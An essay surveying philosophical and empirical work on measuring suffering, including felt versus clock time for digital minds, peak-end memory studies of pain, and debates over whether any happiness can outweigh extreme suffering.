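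Most people's first thought is that felt time is what counts, because a pain is bad for the person who feels it. The same idea has led some researchers to give extra weight to the pains of certain animals. Humans see a light as steady once it flickers about 60 times a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146 times a second, and honeybees and dragonflies at 200 or more. Perhaps a second contains more experience for them than for us. A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which studies animal welfare among other things, estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways. Felt time might also explain why some philosophers think an hour of intense happiness can't make up for an hour of equally intense suffering. People report that time drags when they are in pain and flies when they are happy, so the hour of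 suffering might feel longer.

Mogensen doubts that felt duration makes a pain worse. He first distinguishes felt duration from mistaken beliefs about duration, because a woman who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for her mistake. If felt duration matters, it must be part of the experience itself, and Mogensen examines the two accounts of it that he finds most plausible.

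On the first account, time seems to slow down when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. A student whose steering failed at sixty miles an hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts race during it. Racing thoughts might cause dread or focus attention on the pain, but then they would make the pain more intense, not longer.

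On the second account, experience is a series of separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Counting a pain's frames then seems a natural way to measure it. Mogensen objects that a mind could have continuous experience, with no frames. If we counted any unbroken stretch of such a mind's experience as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

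Frames could also matter if brief, unnoticed gaps of unconsciousness separated them. A faster mind might have shorter gaps and so spend more of each hour in pain. But if each moment of pain lasted 40 milliseconds and each gap lasted 10, closing all the gaps would make the pain only 1.25 times as bad. For a speed-up to make pain a million times worse, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives. Even then, Mogensen points out, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

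Many people find a thought experiment about simulation more persuasive than any theory of felt time. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. People later use the recordings to run several computer simulations of her whole life, one taking less than an hour and another taking decades. Each simulation performs the same computations and, if a computer can feel anything, produces the same experiences. It seems very odd to say that Simone's pains are thousands of times worse in the slow simulation when she could never tell the difference.

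Mogensen replies that we can't call the two lives indistinguishable until we decide which moments of one to compare with which moments of the other. The lives differ at almost every moment if we compare them by the clock, and match perfectly if we compare them by their place in the sequence of Simone's experiences, but the second comparison already assumes that felt time is the right measure. Nor is it enough that some way of matching the moments exists. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels an unvarying pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. We can match every moment of the shorter pain with an identical moment of the longer one, but the longer one is surely worse. This defeats one argument for felt time but doesn't support clock time, because the longer pain presumably contains more felt time too.

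Someone who thinks the mind is a computation might argue that speed cannot matter, because the standard mathematical model of computation specifies a sequence of steps but not how long each step takes. Mogensen answers that this is a well-known gap in the model, since real thinking takes time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also treats physical time as a difficulty for the computational view, and repeats a puzzle from the philosopher Shiller. If someone pauses a computation for a thousand years in the middle of an experience, does the experience stretch over the whole period, or does the subject feel nothing until the computation resumes?

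The puzzle is just as awkward for someone who prefers clock time. A digital computer works in steps, and running it more slowly can simply mean leaving it idle for longer between them. If the idle time counts as time in pain, then a mind paused in agony for a thousand years would suffer for all of them, even though the machine was doing nothing, which is hard to believe. If the idle time doesn't count, the slow simulation of Simone contains no more pain than a fast one on the same hardware, which is close to measuring pain by felt time. Idle intervals could count only when they are short, but it is hard to say where the cutoff would be.

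Mogensen therefore shows that nobody has a good explanation of why felt duration should matter, but he does not show that clock time is a better measure for digital minds. He concedes that a theory he has not thought of might vindicate felt time. Roache's prisoner serves a thousand years in felt time but a single night in clock time. Someone who gave felt time only a one-in-ten chance of being the right measure, and took the weighted average, would still count the sentence as about a hundred years. Averaging over rival moral views is controversial, but one would need to be very confident in clock time to ignore the possibility that felt time matters.

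Whether suffering is measured in felt time or clock time also affects which catastrophes are worst. Running one mind at a thousand times normal speed takes roughly as much computation as running a thousand minds at normal speed. If felt time counts, a calendar year of torment on the same computer is equally bad in both cases. If clock time counts, it is a thousand times worse with the thousand minds.

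### How far apart severe and extreme pain are

Doctors often ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. The ratings rank a patient's pains, but they do not establish that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4, or that the step from 9 to 10 is as small as the step from 2 to 3. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that the human capacity for pleasure and pain spans at least two orders of magnitude, far more than a scale with equal steps would suggest.

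Suppose that pain rated 10 is a hundred times as bad as pain rated 1, and that each step up the scale multiplies the badness by the same amount. A 10 is then about thirteen times as bad as a 5, so an hour of the worst pain is as bad as thirteen hours of middling pain. If a 10 were instead a hundred million times as bad as a 1, the same hour would be as bad as more than three years of continuous middling pain. Anyone who adds up suffering across a population will reach very different totals depending on the range they assume, which they can't get from the ratings. With a wide enough range, a small minority in extreme pain could account for nearly all of the total.

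The most striking evidence comes from people with cluster headaches. Their bouts typically last one to twelve weeks, with several attacks a day, and they often rate the pain 10 out of 10. Many describe it as unlike any other pain they know. Supporters of the hypothesis also cite a pilot survey in which people ranked their most intense experiences and estimated how many times more intense one was than another. They add that brain activity follows a similar pattern, with rare, very large bursts accounting for much of the total.

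This evidence makes it plausible that pains rated at the top of the scale differ greatly in intensity, but it is poor evidence of how much they differ. A patient who has given one pain a 10 cannot give a worse one a higher number, so both get a 10 whether the second is slightly worse or fifty times worse. People who call a pain "a hundred times worse" may only mean that it is much worse. They are also comparing memories, sometimes of pains many years apart. Large bursts of brain activity do not necessarily correspond to large amounts of pain.

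Supporters also appeal to Weber's law, the finding that the stronger a stimulus is, the more it has to change before people notice. This suggests that sensations grow more slowly than the stimuli that cause them. But the hypothesis depends on people's ratings growing more slowly than their sensations, which may be true but isn't established by Weber's law. It would be better to ask patients what they would give up or endure to avoid an attack, such as how many hours of a milder pain they would accept instead. Even then, their answers would depend on whether they gave them during an attack or months later.

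Badness might also rise faster than intensity, a view of pain that Mogensen attributes to Jamie Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka. Suppose that badness is the square of intensity. An hour at intensity 8 followed by an hour at intensity 2 then has a badness of 64 + 4, or 68, whereas two hours at intensity 5 have a badness of 50, although the average intensity is the same. The view seems reasonable, but it makes double-counting easy. A patient who says that an attack is a hundred times worse than a toothache is probably describing its badness rather than its intensity, so we shouldn't square the hundred.

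### Why memory is a poor guide to duration

Psychologists have found that when people are asked how bad a long pain was, their answers reflect its intensity much better than its length.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice, once with each hand. In the short trial, the student kept his hand in water at 14°C for sixty seconds. The long trial began the same way, but he then kept his hand in for another thirty seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant, though less so. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 did.

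The students' choices depended largely on how the long trial ended. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly fell during its last thirty seconds, 17 preferred the long trial. The other 11 split almost evenly. Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use this when choosing, and one muttered when he compared the durations that his choice didn't seem to make much sense.

An earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe found the same pattern in patients who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad the patients later judged them to be. Discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted those judgements well.

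*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then reported a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which prolonged the procedure but made its end less painful. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10 on average, against 2.5 for the others. Afterwards they rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 against 4.9.

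The trial is better evidence about endings than about duration, because the procedures in the two groups differed in length by only about a minute on average. But Redelmeier and colleagues also compared patients whose procedures differed much more in length. The correlation between a procedure's length and the patient's later rating was only 0.10, compared with 0.56 for average pain. Longer procedures were no milder than shorter ones, so they generally involved more pain in total, but patients remembered them as little worse.

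Other researchers have found the effect often enough that it is unlikely to be a fluke. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found that the worst and final moments had a large effect on how people evaluated past experiences, and a stronger effect than duration had. The effect may not extend to much longer periods, though. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports, in its review of earlier work, that the influence of peaks and endings weakens some weeks after the event. When people judge a whole day, the best predictor of their judgment is the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted.

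Kahneman and colleagues conclude from these experiments that the students who chose the long trial made a mistake, though one could instead conclude that duration matters less than we thought. They doubt that any student offered a dry towel after sixty seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, considers whether doctors should add some milder pain so that patients remember less pain, and argues that the findings raise no serious ethical dilemma. A doctor might sometimes be right to do it, if a better memory brought the patient back for an examination that could save their life. That would be a reason to accept a little more pain now, as one does with an injection.

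These results matter most when the only evidence of a long ordeal is what someone says afterwards. Survivors might describe two ordeals similarly if both were equally bad at their worst and at their end, even if one lasted ten times as long. Their descriptions would then understate the difference. A digital mind's memories would be even less reliable if its owner could edit them.

### Years that people would rather not live

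Health economists ask about much longer periods, though usually hypothetical ones. They often value treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years. In the simplest version, they multiply a fixed value for each state of health by the number of years a patient spends in it. This makes the fiftieth year in a state worth as much as the first, and implies that if living one year in pain is better than dying, living fifty is better still.

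In 1982, Sutherland and colleagues reported that the longer people would have to live in a very poor state of health, the larger the share who would rather die. Economists use the term "maximal endurable time" for the point at which further years become unwelcome. *On the assessment of preferences for health and duration* (Stalmeier, Lamers and colleagues, 2007) likewise found that people value moderate and severe states less the longer they last.

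*Testing non-monotonicity in health preferences* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Martinez-Perez and colleagues, 2024) examined this in more detail with 90 economics students in Spain. The students considered seven states of health, from being moderately anxious or depressed, with no other problems, to being bedridden in extreme pain. For each state, they ranked living in it for 0, 13, 24, 38 or 57 more years, and in separate sessions they chose between those durations two at a time. In the rankings, 64 students wanted more years up to some point and fewer after it for at least one state. In the pairwise choices, 43 students did. The pattern was most common for a state that combined extreme pain with being unable to wash, dress or carry on one's usual activities, where 49% of the students showed it in the rankings and 43% in the choices.

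For the worst state, the pattern was much rarer, at 15% and 19%. Most of the students wanted as few years of it as possible, ideally none. They seem to have thought this state bad from the start. But apart from immediate death, the shortest period offered was thirteen years. A student who would have put up with two years of extreme pain, but not thirteen, would have given the same answers as one who would not have put up with a day. So we can't tell from the study whether extreme pain becomes unendurable only after a while.

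A maximal endurable time also does not mean that the pain itself gets worse. Someone might want ten more years in a bad state to see a child grow up, and no more after that. The pain could be equally bad every year while the reasons for putting up with it run out. Or hopelessness could build up and make each year harder than the last. Either way, the value of a period of life is not proportional to its length.

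The answers also depend on how the question is asked. For one of the states in the Spanish study, a third of the students' choices contradicted their own rankings. In *Maximal endurable time states and the standard gamble*, Stalmeier and Verheijen (2013) also found preference reversals when they asked 59 people about living with migraine for ten or twenty years. Healthy young people may also be bad at imagining illness. In a study of 159 people in Germany, Weyler and Gandjour (2011) found that those who had never had depression were less likely to set a maximal endurable time for it than those who had. If that holds more widely, people who have only imagined a terrible condition tend to underestimate how hard it is to keep living with it.

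This evidence is very far from the case of a mind tormented for a thousand years. The hospital studies cover only minutes, and the students in the Spanish study only imagined longer periods, up to 57 years. Human suffering is also limited because people faint, fall asleep, get used to things and die. Someone in control of a digital mind might remove all of these limits, so such a mind might suffer more than any human has reported. It might also feel pain only faintly, or not at all.

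Some comparisons don't require any of this evidence. One torment is worse than another if it is equally intense at every moment but lasts longer, whatever anyone remembers of it, or if it lasts equally long but is more intense throughout. The evidence is of little use for comparing a year of extreme pain with a thousand years of moderate pain, which would require knowing how much extra duration makes up for a given difference in intensity. Some people hold that no amount of milder pain would be as bad as pain above a certain intensity, and studies like these could hardly prove them right or wrong.

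### One long torment or many short ones

Suppose someone can either torment one digital mind for a thousand years or make a thousand copies of it and torment each for a year. The pain is equally intense in both cases, and every mind runs at normal speed. A total utilitarian would say the two are equally bad, but many people would think the single long torment is worse.

They may be thinking of suffering that the comparison is supposed to leave out. After five hundred years, the single mind would remember centuries of pain and expect centuries more, and its despair might be worse than anything the copies feel. That would be a good reason to think its torment worse, but only because the despair adds to the total. To find out whether concentration matters in itself, we have to imagine that the totals are equal with the despair included.

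Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Mogensen mentions that, on one interpretation, it could make the moral badness of pain rise faster than its intensity. If we apply it to whole lives, it could also make badness rise faster than duration. Suppose the moral badness of a life of torment is the square of its length in years. The single mind's 1,000 years of torment then score 1,000,000, while the 1,000 copies' one-year torments score 1,000 altogether. With an exponent of 1.1, the single torment would be only about twice as bad as the thousand short ones. So someone who is sure that concentrating suffering in one life makes it worse still has to decide how much worse.

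Prioritarians also have to decide whether to look at whole lives or single moments. At any given moment, each of the copies is just as badly off as the single mind would be, so if what matters is how badly off someone is at the time, concentrating the suffering in one mind makes no difference. The case for looking at whole lives is that a victim who has one terrible year may have many good ones before or after it, whereas a thousand years of torment would outweigh the good in any ordinary life. But the copies would have no good years afterward if their owner deleted each of them at the end of its year.

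An argument on the other side is that tormenting a thousand minds wrongs a thousand victims, each with a complaint of its own. But none of them lives through a thousand years of pain, as the single mind does, and this is probably why the single mind's torment seems so much worse.

A variation on the example makes me doubt that the difference can be very large.

 

Suppose the owner of the single mind resets it to its starting state every New Year, erasing its memory. Each of its thousand years then feels exactly like a copy's single year. If it still counts as one victim, squaring the years makes its torment a thousand times worse than the copies' combined torment, although no moment of it feels any different. If the resets make it a thousand victims, an owner could make a torment a thousand times less bad by erasing the memory of it, which is just as hard to accept when the despair is already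 counted in the total. Giving long torments only mild extra weight avoids the worst of this problem, because the result then depends much less on how we count the victims.

The two cases also call for different safeguards. Requiring a welfare check before anyone runs a mind past a certain time limit would help prevent the thousand-year torment. If that limit were longer than a year, the rule wouldn't protect the thousand copies, and a limit on copying would also be needed.

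## Deciding whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Even if we could measure suffering perfectly, we would not know how much happiness makes up for it, or whether any amount could. Two people can agree on exactly how bad some suffering is and still disagree about whether a joyful world that contains it is better than no world.

### From equal weight to suffering alone

Total utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), is sympathetic to this view and argues against every rival view that gives suffering more weight. He accepts that in many common cases relieving suffering does more good than promoting happiness, and thinks this best explains why the rival views look attractive.

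Others hold that suffering counts for more even in theory. In a reply to Ord, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) names Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist as holding such a view. He also thinks many people would accept what James Griffin called the weak negative doctrine, that we have a duty to promote happiness but a stronger duty to eliminate suffering.

Ord doubts that giving suffering extra weight means anything. To say that suffering counts three times as much as happiness, we need a unit of each, and there is no natural way to tell how much joy is the same size as one unit of pain. If we choose the units so that one of each matters equally, equal weight is true by definition. The only other common scale Ord can think of is how much each contributes to a person's own welfare, but extra weight on that scale can require us to prevent trades that make everyone better off. Suppose everyone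 wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 of happiness. Each person would gain 5 units of welfare, but at three to one the trade scores 10 − 15, or −5 per person, so we would have to prevent it.

Knutsson answers that total utilitarians need a common unit just as much, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer their view. He also objects to Ord's everyday examples, such as sprinting for a bus to get to the theatre on time. A healthy person who runs for a bus may not be suffering, and someone who works hard may be avoiding worse suffering later. These objections are fair to the examples, but they don't answer the numerical case, where the suffering is real and has no further effects. A better answer is to restrict the extra weight to trades between people. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, reports that Richard Ryder thinks a person's pleasure can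 make up for that person's own pain but not for anyone else's. This view permits Ord's trade, because the people who suffer are the ones who gain.

On a lexical view with a threshold, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, finds this idea plausible and lists Jamie Mayerfeld and Ingemar Hedenius among the philosophers who seem sympathetic to it. Vinding's principle of sympathy for intense suffering is a similar view. Mogensen has argued for a threshold on different grounds, starting from principles for comparing populations.

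Clark Wolf also rejects exchange rates between happiness and suffering. *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* (Wolf 2004) imagines six billion people who are miserable through no fault of their own. One policy would give all of them good lives. The other would leave them miserable but add many blissfully happy people. If it adds enough of them, total utilitarianism favors the second policy, and so does a view that counts suffering a thousand times as much as happiness. Wolf thinks choosing it would be a moral mistake. He quotes Sissy Jupe in Dickens's *Hard Times*, who thought starvation was just as hard on the starving however many other people had enough to eat. Knutsson describes an earlier theory of Wolf's as ranking outcomes first by how much misery they contain.

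Most readers will probably agree with Wolf about the two policies, but their reason may be that the happiness goes to people who would not otherwise exist. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry would reject the second policy for that reason alone, even if they don't think misery takes priority over happiness. A cleaner test would give the extra happiness to people who already exist and are only moderately content.

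The most extreme view is that only suffering counts. Knutsson cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argues that only pain matters morally. Ord objects with the example of a utopia without any suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving its people with muzak and potatoes. If only suffering counts, preventing this loss doesn't matter. If happiness counts only as a tie-breaker, preventing the loss does matter, but it would still be right to reduce the utopia to muzak and potatoes to spare one inhabitant a prick from a rose thorn. Letting happiness outweigh suffering below some threshold of severity avoids both results. Critics also charge these views with favouring extinction, but whether they do depends on how they rank whole futures.

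### What adding up welfare takes for granted

In an essay addressed to utilitarians, Aaron Bergman defends a threshold from within their own view. He accepts that only consequences for how beings feel matter, that everyone counts equally, that a world's value is the sum of the welfare in it, and that we should maximize that sum. But he thinks these premises don't imply that enough happiness can offset any suffering, as many people assume. In his view, that conclusion needs a further premise, that welfare behaves like the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a line.

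If value adds up like real numbers, enough small pleasures can outweigh any torment, because any positive real number added to itself enough times will exceed any other. But some things can be added without behaving this way. Suppose we describe each world by a pair of numbers, the first for extreme suffering and the second for everything else. We compare the first numbers, and look at the second only if the first are equal, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. A world with one unit of extreme suffering and a trillion units of happiness is (−1, 1,000,000,000,000), which ranks below an empty world, (0, 0). We can still add these pairs. For example, (−1, 5) and (0, 7) make (−1, 12), which is better than (−1, 5) because the extra happiness still counts.

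Even if a utilitarian defines a sum as a sum of real numbers, the definition doesn't settle whether joy and torment can be added that way. Bergman is right about this, but it shows only that a utilitarian can consistently deny that happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, not that anyone should.

Defenders of offsetting also appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, the person chooses as if they assigned each outcome a real number and maximized the expected value of that number. Three of the axioms are completeness, transitivity and independence. Completeness means that any two options can be compared. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of some other outcome into two options does not change which is better.

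Bergman rejects the fourth axiom, continuity. Under this axiom, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Let A be a flourishing world worth 100, B a mediocre one worth 60, and C a torment worth −1,000,000. The gamble is as good as B when the chance of torment is about 1 in 25,000. If the torment were a hundred times worse, the chance would have to be about 1 in 2.5 million, but it would still be above zero. Bergman holds that if the suffering is extreme enough, no gamble that risks it is as good as B.

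People can reject continuity without being confused. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but leave the person worse off than at the start. Bergman's ordering is transitive, so nobody can exploit him this way. His ordering does have a problem with small probabilities, because a tiny chance of torment can override everything else.

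### Seventy years of torture for any amount of bliss

Bergman's case that some suffering cannot be offset rests mainly on a thought experiment. He imagines a perfectly rational being who cares only about its own pleasure and pain and knows exactly what every experience feels like. The being will live through every life in the world, so a utilitarian who cares only about feelings would consider whatever is best for it to be best overall. Bergman asks whether it would accept seventy years of the worst torture conceivable, followed by as much bliss as it likes. He would refuse, and he believes the ideal being would too.

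One critic who discussed the essay with him thought the being should accept, and questioned what a refusal would show. Ten billion years of bliss, 10¹⁰⁰ years, and a number of years with ten billion digits may all seem equally inadequate, though each is vastly larger than the one before. If our reactions don't change with the size of the offer, a refusal can't show whether no amount of bliss would be enough or the right amount is just more than we can picture, because we would expect people to refuse in either case.

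Varying the length of the torture raises a similar doubt. If nothing can offset suffering of this intensity, seventy minutes of it should be as unacceptable as seventy years or seventy billion years, but many people would find seventy minutes much easier to consider. Bergman had meant to say that even the briefest moment was too much, but by the end of the essay he was unsure. Some people might also accept the torture if they could give the bliss to others. Bergman discounts this variation because he thinks our judgement is more reliable when only our own interests are at stake.

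He answers the charge of bias by saying that the ideal being has no biases, so people who would refuse, but think the being would accept, must suppose that their own biases have survived an exercise designed to remove them. That seems quite likely, though, because we only imagine the ideal being, and we do so with brains that respond in much the same way to a billion years as to a trillion.

We can also fail to imagine how bad the suffering would be. Most people are comfortable when they consider the offer, and even those who have been in terrible pain cannot recreate it in memory. Bergman quotes a patient with cluster headaches who had days of thinking that, if the pain did not stop, the only thing to do would be to jump off the building. Someone in that state might refuse the offer more firmly than we do. Their refusal would be evidence of how bad the pain is, but a person desperate for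 it to stop is poorly placed to judge a billion years of bliss. Evolution may also have biased us against the offer, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few seconds but can only improve them slowly. Bergman admits that this argument has some force.

The refusal is still good evidence against a low exchange rate. If one year of bliss made up for one year of torture, a century of bliss would outweigh the seventy years of torture, and a century is not hard to imagine. Someone who refuses even seven thousand years of bliss rejects a rate of a hundred to one. The experiment therefore supports a high rate much better than it supports an infinite one.

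Whether happiness can ever outweigh extreme suffering might make little difference in practice. Another critic pointed out that someone could keep Bergman's priorities without his theoretical problems by holding that it would take trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset one second of a cluster headache. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* likewise treats strict priority in practice as compatible with rejecting it in theory. But anyone who takes this position has to defend such a steep exchange rate, and if the rate is finite, new evidence about pain or pleasure could lower it.

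Bergman also appeals to deals in which some beings suffer and others benefit. If happiness can offset any suffering, it would be good to create someone and boil them alive for a trillion years, provided that enough happy beings were created as part of the deal. Vinding uses the older example of a victim tortured in the Colosseum for the pleasure of a large crowd. Almost everyone recoils from both. But in the Colosseum case we may be objecting to sadistic pleasure or to the violation of the victim's rights, and it is hard to imagine the boiling without feeling that somebody has used the victim. A utilitarian who thinks that only feelings matter can't explain these reactions this way, but other people can, while still believing that happiness can offset any suffering.

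### Ninety small steps

The usual objection to a threshold is that suffering comes in degrees. Philosophers call this the sequence or spectrum argument, and Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels published early versions of it in the 1990s. It starts with one person in torment at intensity 100, on a scale where 1 is a mild pain. If we cut the intensity by 5% but inflict the pain on ten people, the result seems worse, since each of them is nearly as badly off as the first person was. We can then repeat the step.

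| Cuts | Intensity | Sufferers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 95 | 10 |
| 2 | 90.25 | 100 |
| 45 | 9.94 | 10⁴⁵ |
| 90 | 0.99 | 10⁹⁰ |

If every step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then 10⁹⁰ mild pains are worse than one torment. The observable universe contains far fewer atoms than that, so nobody will ever face the choice. But someone who thinks preventing a torment takes priority over preventing any number of mild pains still has to reject the conclusion.

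The argument does not assume that badness is intensity multiplied by the number of sufferers. On that measure, 102 mild pains would already be worse than the torment. Nor does the argument depend on the factor of ten. Someone who thinks it would take a million people at 95 to be worse than one at 100, and the same ratio at every later step, would still reach a finite number of mild pains, 10⁵⁴⁰.

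Ord makes a similar argument about happiness. If a happy year makes up for one pinprick, and the agony of a million people is only some finite number of times as bad as a pinprick, then enough happiness should be able to make up for the agony. He thinks a defender of the threshold must accept a strange break somewhere to avoid this conclusion. One of two almost identical pains might be infinitely worse than the other, one more pinprick might make things infinitely worse, or some small improvement might be impossible to bring about with any amount of extra happiness.

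### Denying a step or blurring the line

One response is to accept a break in the scale of suffering, where no amount of suffering below the break can be worse than suffering above it. *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) cites Justin Klocksiem, who puts the break between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding argues that this is less strange than it sounds, because many people already accept that no number of neutral moments is worse than one slightly unpleasant one, although the two feel almost the same. Perhaps genuine pain adds a new dimension of badness, as if a second circuit in the brain had begun to fire.

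The comparison makes the break easier to understand, but it also exposes a problem. A neutral moment isn't bad at all, so a trillion of them aren't bad either. But discomfort just short of genuine pain is bad, and if the second circuit can fire very weakly, the faintest trace of genuine pain would take priority over any amount of even the worst discomfort that involves no genuine pain.

Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved a result that suggests a subtler way to resist the argument. Vinding (2020) illustrates it in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* with torture and stubbed toes. Suppose three seconds of torture are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second isn't. In the sequence from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torture, enough instances of each harm are worse than one instance of the next. Yet no number of stubbed toes is worse than three seconds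 of torture.

So the critic also needs comparisons that start from many sufferers. The second cut in the table already starts from ten people at 95, and after forty-five cuts there are 10⁴⁵ people at about 10. A defender of the threshold can agree that ten people suffering at one level is worse than one person suffering at the level above, but deny that any number of people at the lower level is worse than a large enough crowd at the higher one. That denial seems hard to justify, because if ten of the milder pains are worse than one of the harsher, we could match ten people with each member of the crowd and add up the results.

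The defender could deny that badness adds up in this way. Suppose the first mild pain has a badness of 1, the second of ½, the third of ¼ and so on, so that the total never reaches 2. If a severe pain has a badness of 1.5, three mild pains are worse than one severe pain, but no number of mild pains is worse than two severe ones. The drawback is that my toothache matters less if strangers on another planet have toothaches too. Vinding suggests the badness might level off only when we compare pains of different intensities, so that each toothache would still count in full when we compare toothaches with each other. But a funder whose programmes would relieve both toothaches and torment would then need to know which way to count.

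Another response is that the threshold is vague. Knutsson points out in his reply to Ord that people can be clearly bald or clearly not bald even though no single hair makes the difference. Severe suffering might shade into mild suffering in the same way. Some philosophers describe vagueness with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. On this view, "this pain is worse than any number of those" might be completely true of torment and mild discomfort but only slightly true of two pains that are close in severity.

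Whether this blocks the ninety-step argument depends on which version of transitivity we use. Suppose the claim that things get worse is true to degree 0.99 at each step. The conclusion about 10⁹⁰ mild pains is also true to degree 0.99 if a chain of claims is as true as its least true claim, but only to degree 0.1 if the shortfalls add up. Knutsson (2021) shows that several strong versions of transitivity make the argument valid and that weaker ones don't. He tentatively finds most of the strong versions problematic, but a few might be acceptable, and those are enough to make the argument valid.

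Even if vagueness blocks the argument, someone may still have to choose between helping one person suffering at intensity 60 and helping a million at 57. It would be odd if so much depended on so slight a difference. For the same reason, Sider objects to sending borderline sinners to heaven or hell.

### Thresholds of intensity and of total suffering

Defenders of a threshold must also say what it is a threshold of. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, written by a friend of Bergman's, argues that both obvious answers fail.

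If extreme suffering is defined by a threshold of intensity, sparing one person pain just above it takes priority over sparing any number of people pain just below it. Suppose a mugger will inflict extreme suffering on someone unless you inflict slightly milder suffering on a million others. On this view, you should agree, and keep agreeing each time he demands ten more victims. Total utilitarians accept terrible suffering in exchange for enough happiness, but this trade produces no happiness. It only spares one person something slightly worse than what enormous numbers of people suffer instead.

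If the threshold applies to total suffering, milder pains can add up to something that no happiness can offset, and the mugger no longer wins. But if the world were so close to the threshold that someone stepping on a Lego brick would cross it, preventing that step would matter more than giving billions of people the greatest joy imaginable. Whether it is fine to poke someone with a paperclip in exchange for ice cream could also depend on whether somebody broke a leg 10,000 years ago. And if past suffering counts, the real world may have crossed the threshold long ago, in which case preventing even slight pains would now take priority over all happiness.

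A third possibility is a threshold that applies to each person separately. As Vinding describes it, Mayerfeld's view concerns a certain intensity and duration of suffering. Vinding notes that a defender could require one person to undergo all of it. Broken legs in other galaxies would then make no difference, but part of each problem remains. One of Bergman's critics thought it strange to prevent a single hour-long cluster headache rather than a million that last five minutes each. If the threshold were exactly an hour, the few seconds that complete the hour would also matter far more than the seconds before them.

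Bergman replied that the essay begs the question. To say that a million people just below the threshold suffer more in total than one person above it assumes that both belong on a single scale, which he denies. He also thinks that suffering described as barely less than extreme would feel completely different. We could make a torment less bad over and over without reaching that lower level, just as we can start from 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on without reaching 0.2.

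The arithmetic is correct, since those subtractions add up to only ½. But they fall short because each is much smaller than the one before. Each cut in the table removes 5% of what is left, and the cuts do reach the bottom. Bergman's other comparison is with infinity, from which we could keep subtracting whole numbers without ever reaching a very large finite one. That comparison would help him if extreme suffering were infinitely intense, but people pass from mild pain to agony and back through finite physical changes. *Against Negative Utilitarianism* gives the example of scalding water, which can cool gradually until it is only a slight inconvenience.

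Vinding (2020) explains in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that examples about heat can be deceptive. One sequence begins with a day of burning at 500°C, followed by ten days at 490°C and a hundred days at 480°C, and ends with 10⁴⁵ days at 50°C. Anyone who spent that long at 50°C would eventually feel much worse than uncomfortably hot, so the sequence does not descend from agony to mild discomfort, as it seems to. Vinding would rather define the threshold by the sufferer's state of mind, for example as the point where the pain is so intense that the person can no longer consent to it. He accepts that this probably comes in degrees.

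One of Bergman's critics also distinguished temperature from feeling, but drew a different lesson. Water at 35°C is tolerable for a long time, but above about 40°C it quickly becomes much less tolerable because the nerve endings that respond to painful heat start to fire. If we count nerve signals rather than degrees, the sudden change may disappear. We could then imagine reducing the number, frequency and duration of the signals a little at a time. For Bergman to be right, a slight reduction must at some point make an enormous difference to how the pain feels.

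Bergman tries to make the threshold less abrupt by supposing that the happiness needed to offset a pain rises ever more steeply as the pain nears the threshold. For instance, offsetting might take 100 units of happiness at intensity 50, 900 at 90 and 9,900 at 99, and be impossible at 100. This curve has no sudden jump below 100. But no amount of happiness offsets a pain at 100, while 1,900 units offset one at 95, even if the two pains feel nearly the same. Pains closer to 100 require more happiness, but still a finite amount. When asked why the requirement should grow without limit, Bergman said mainly that it seemed intuitive to him.

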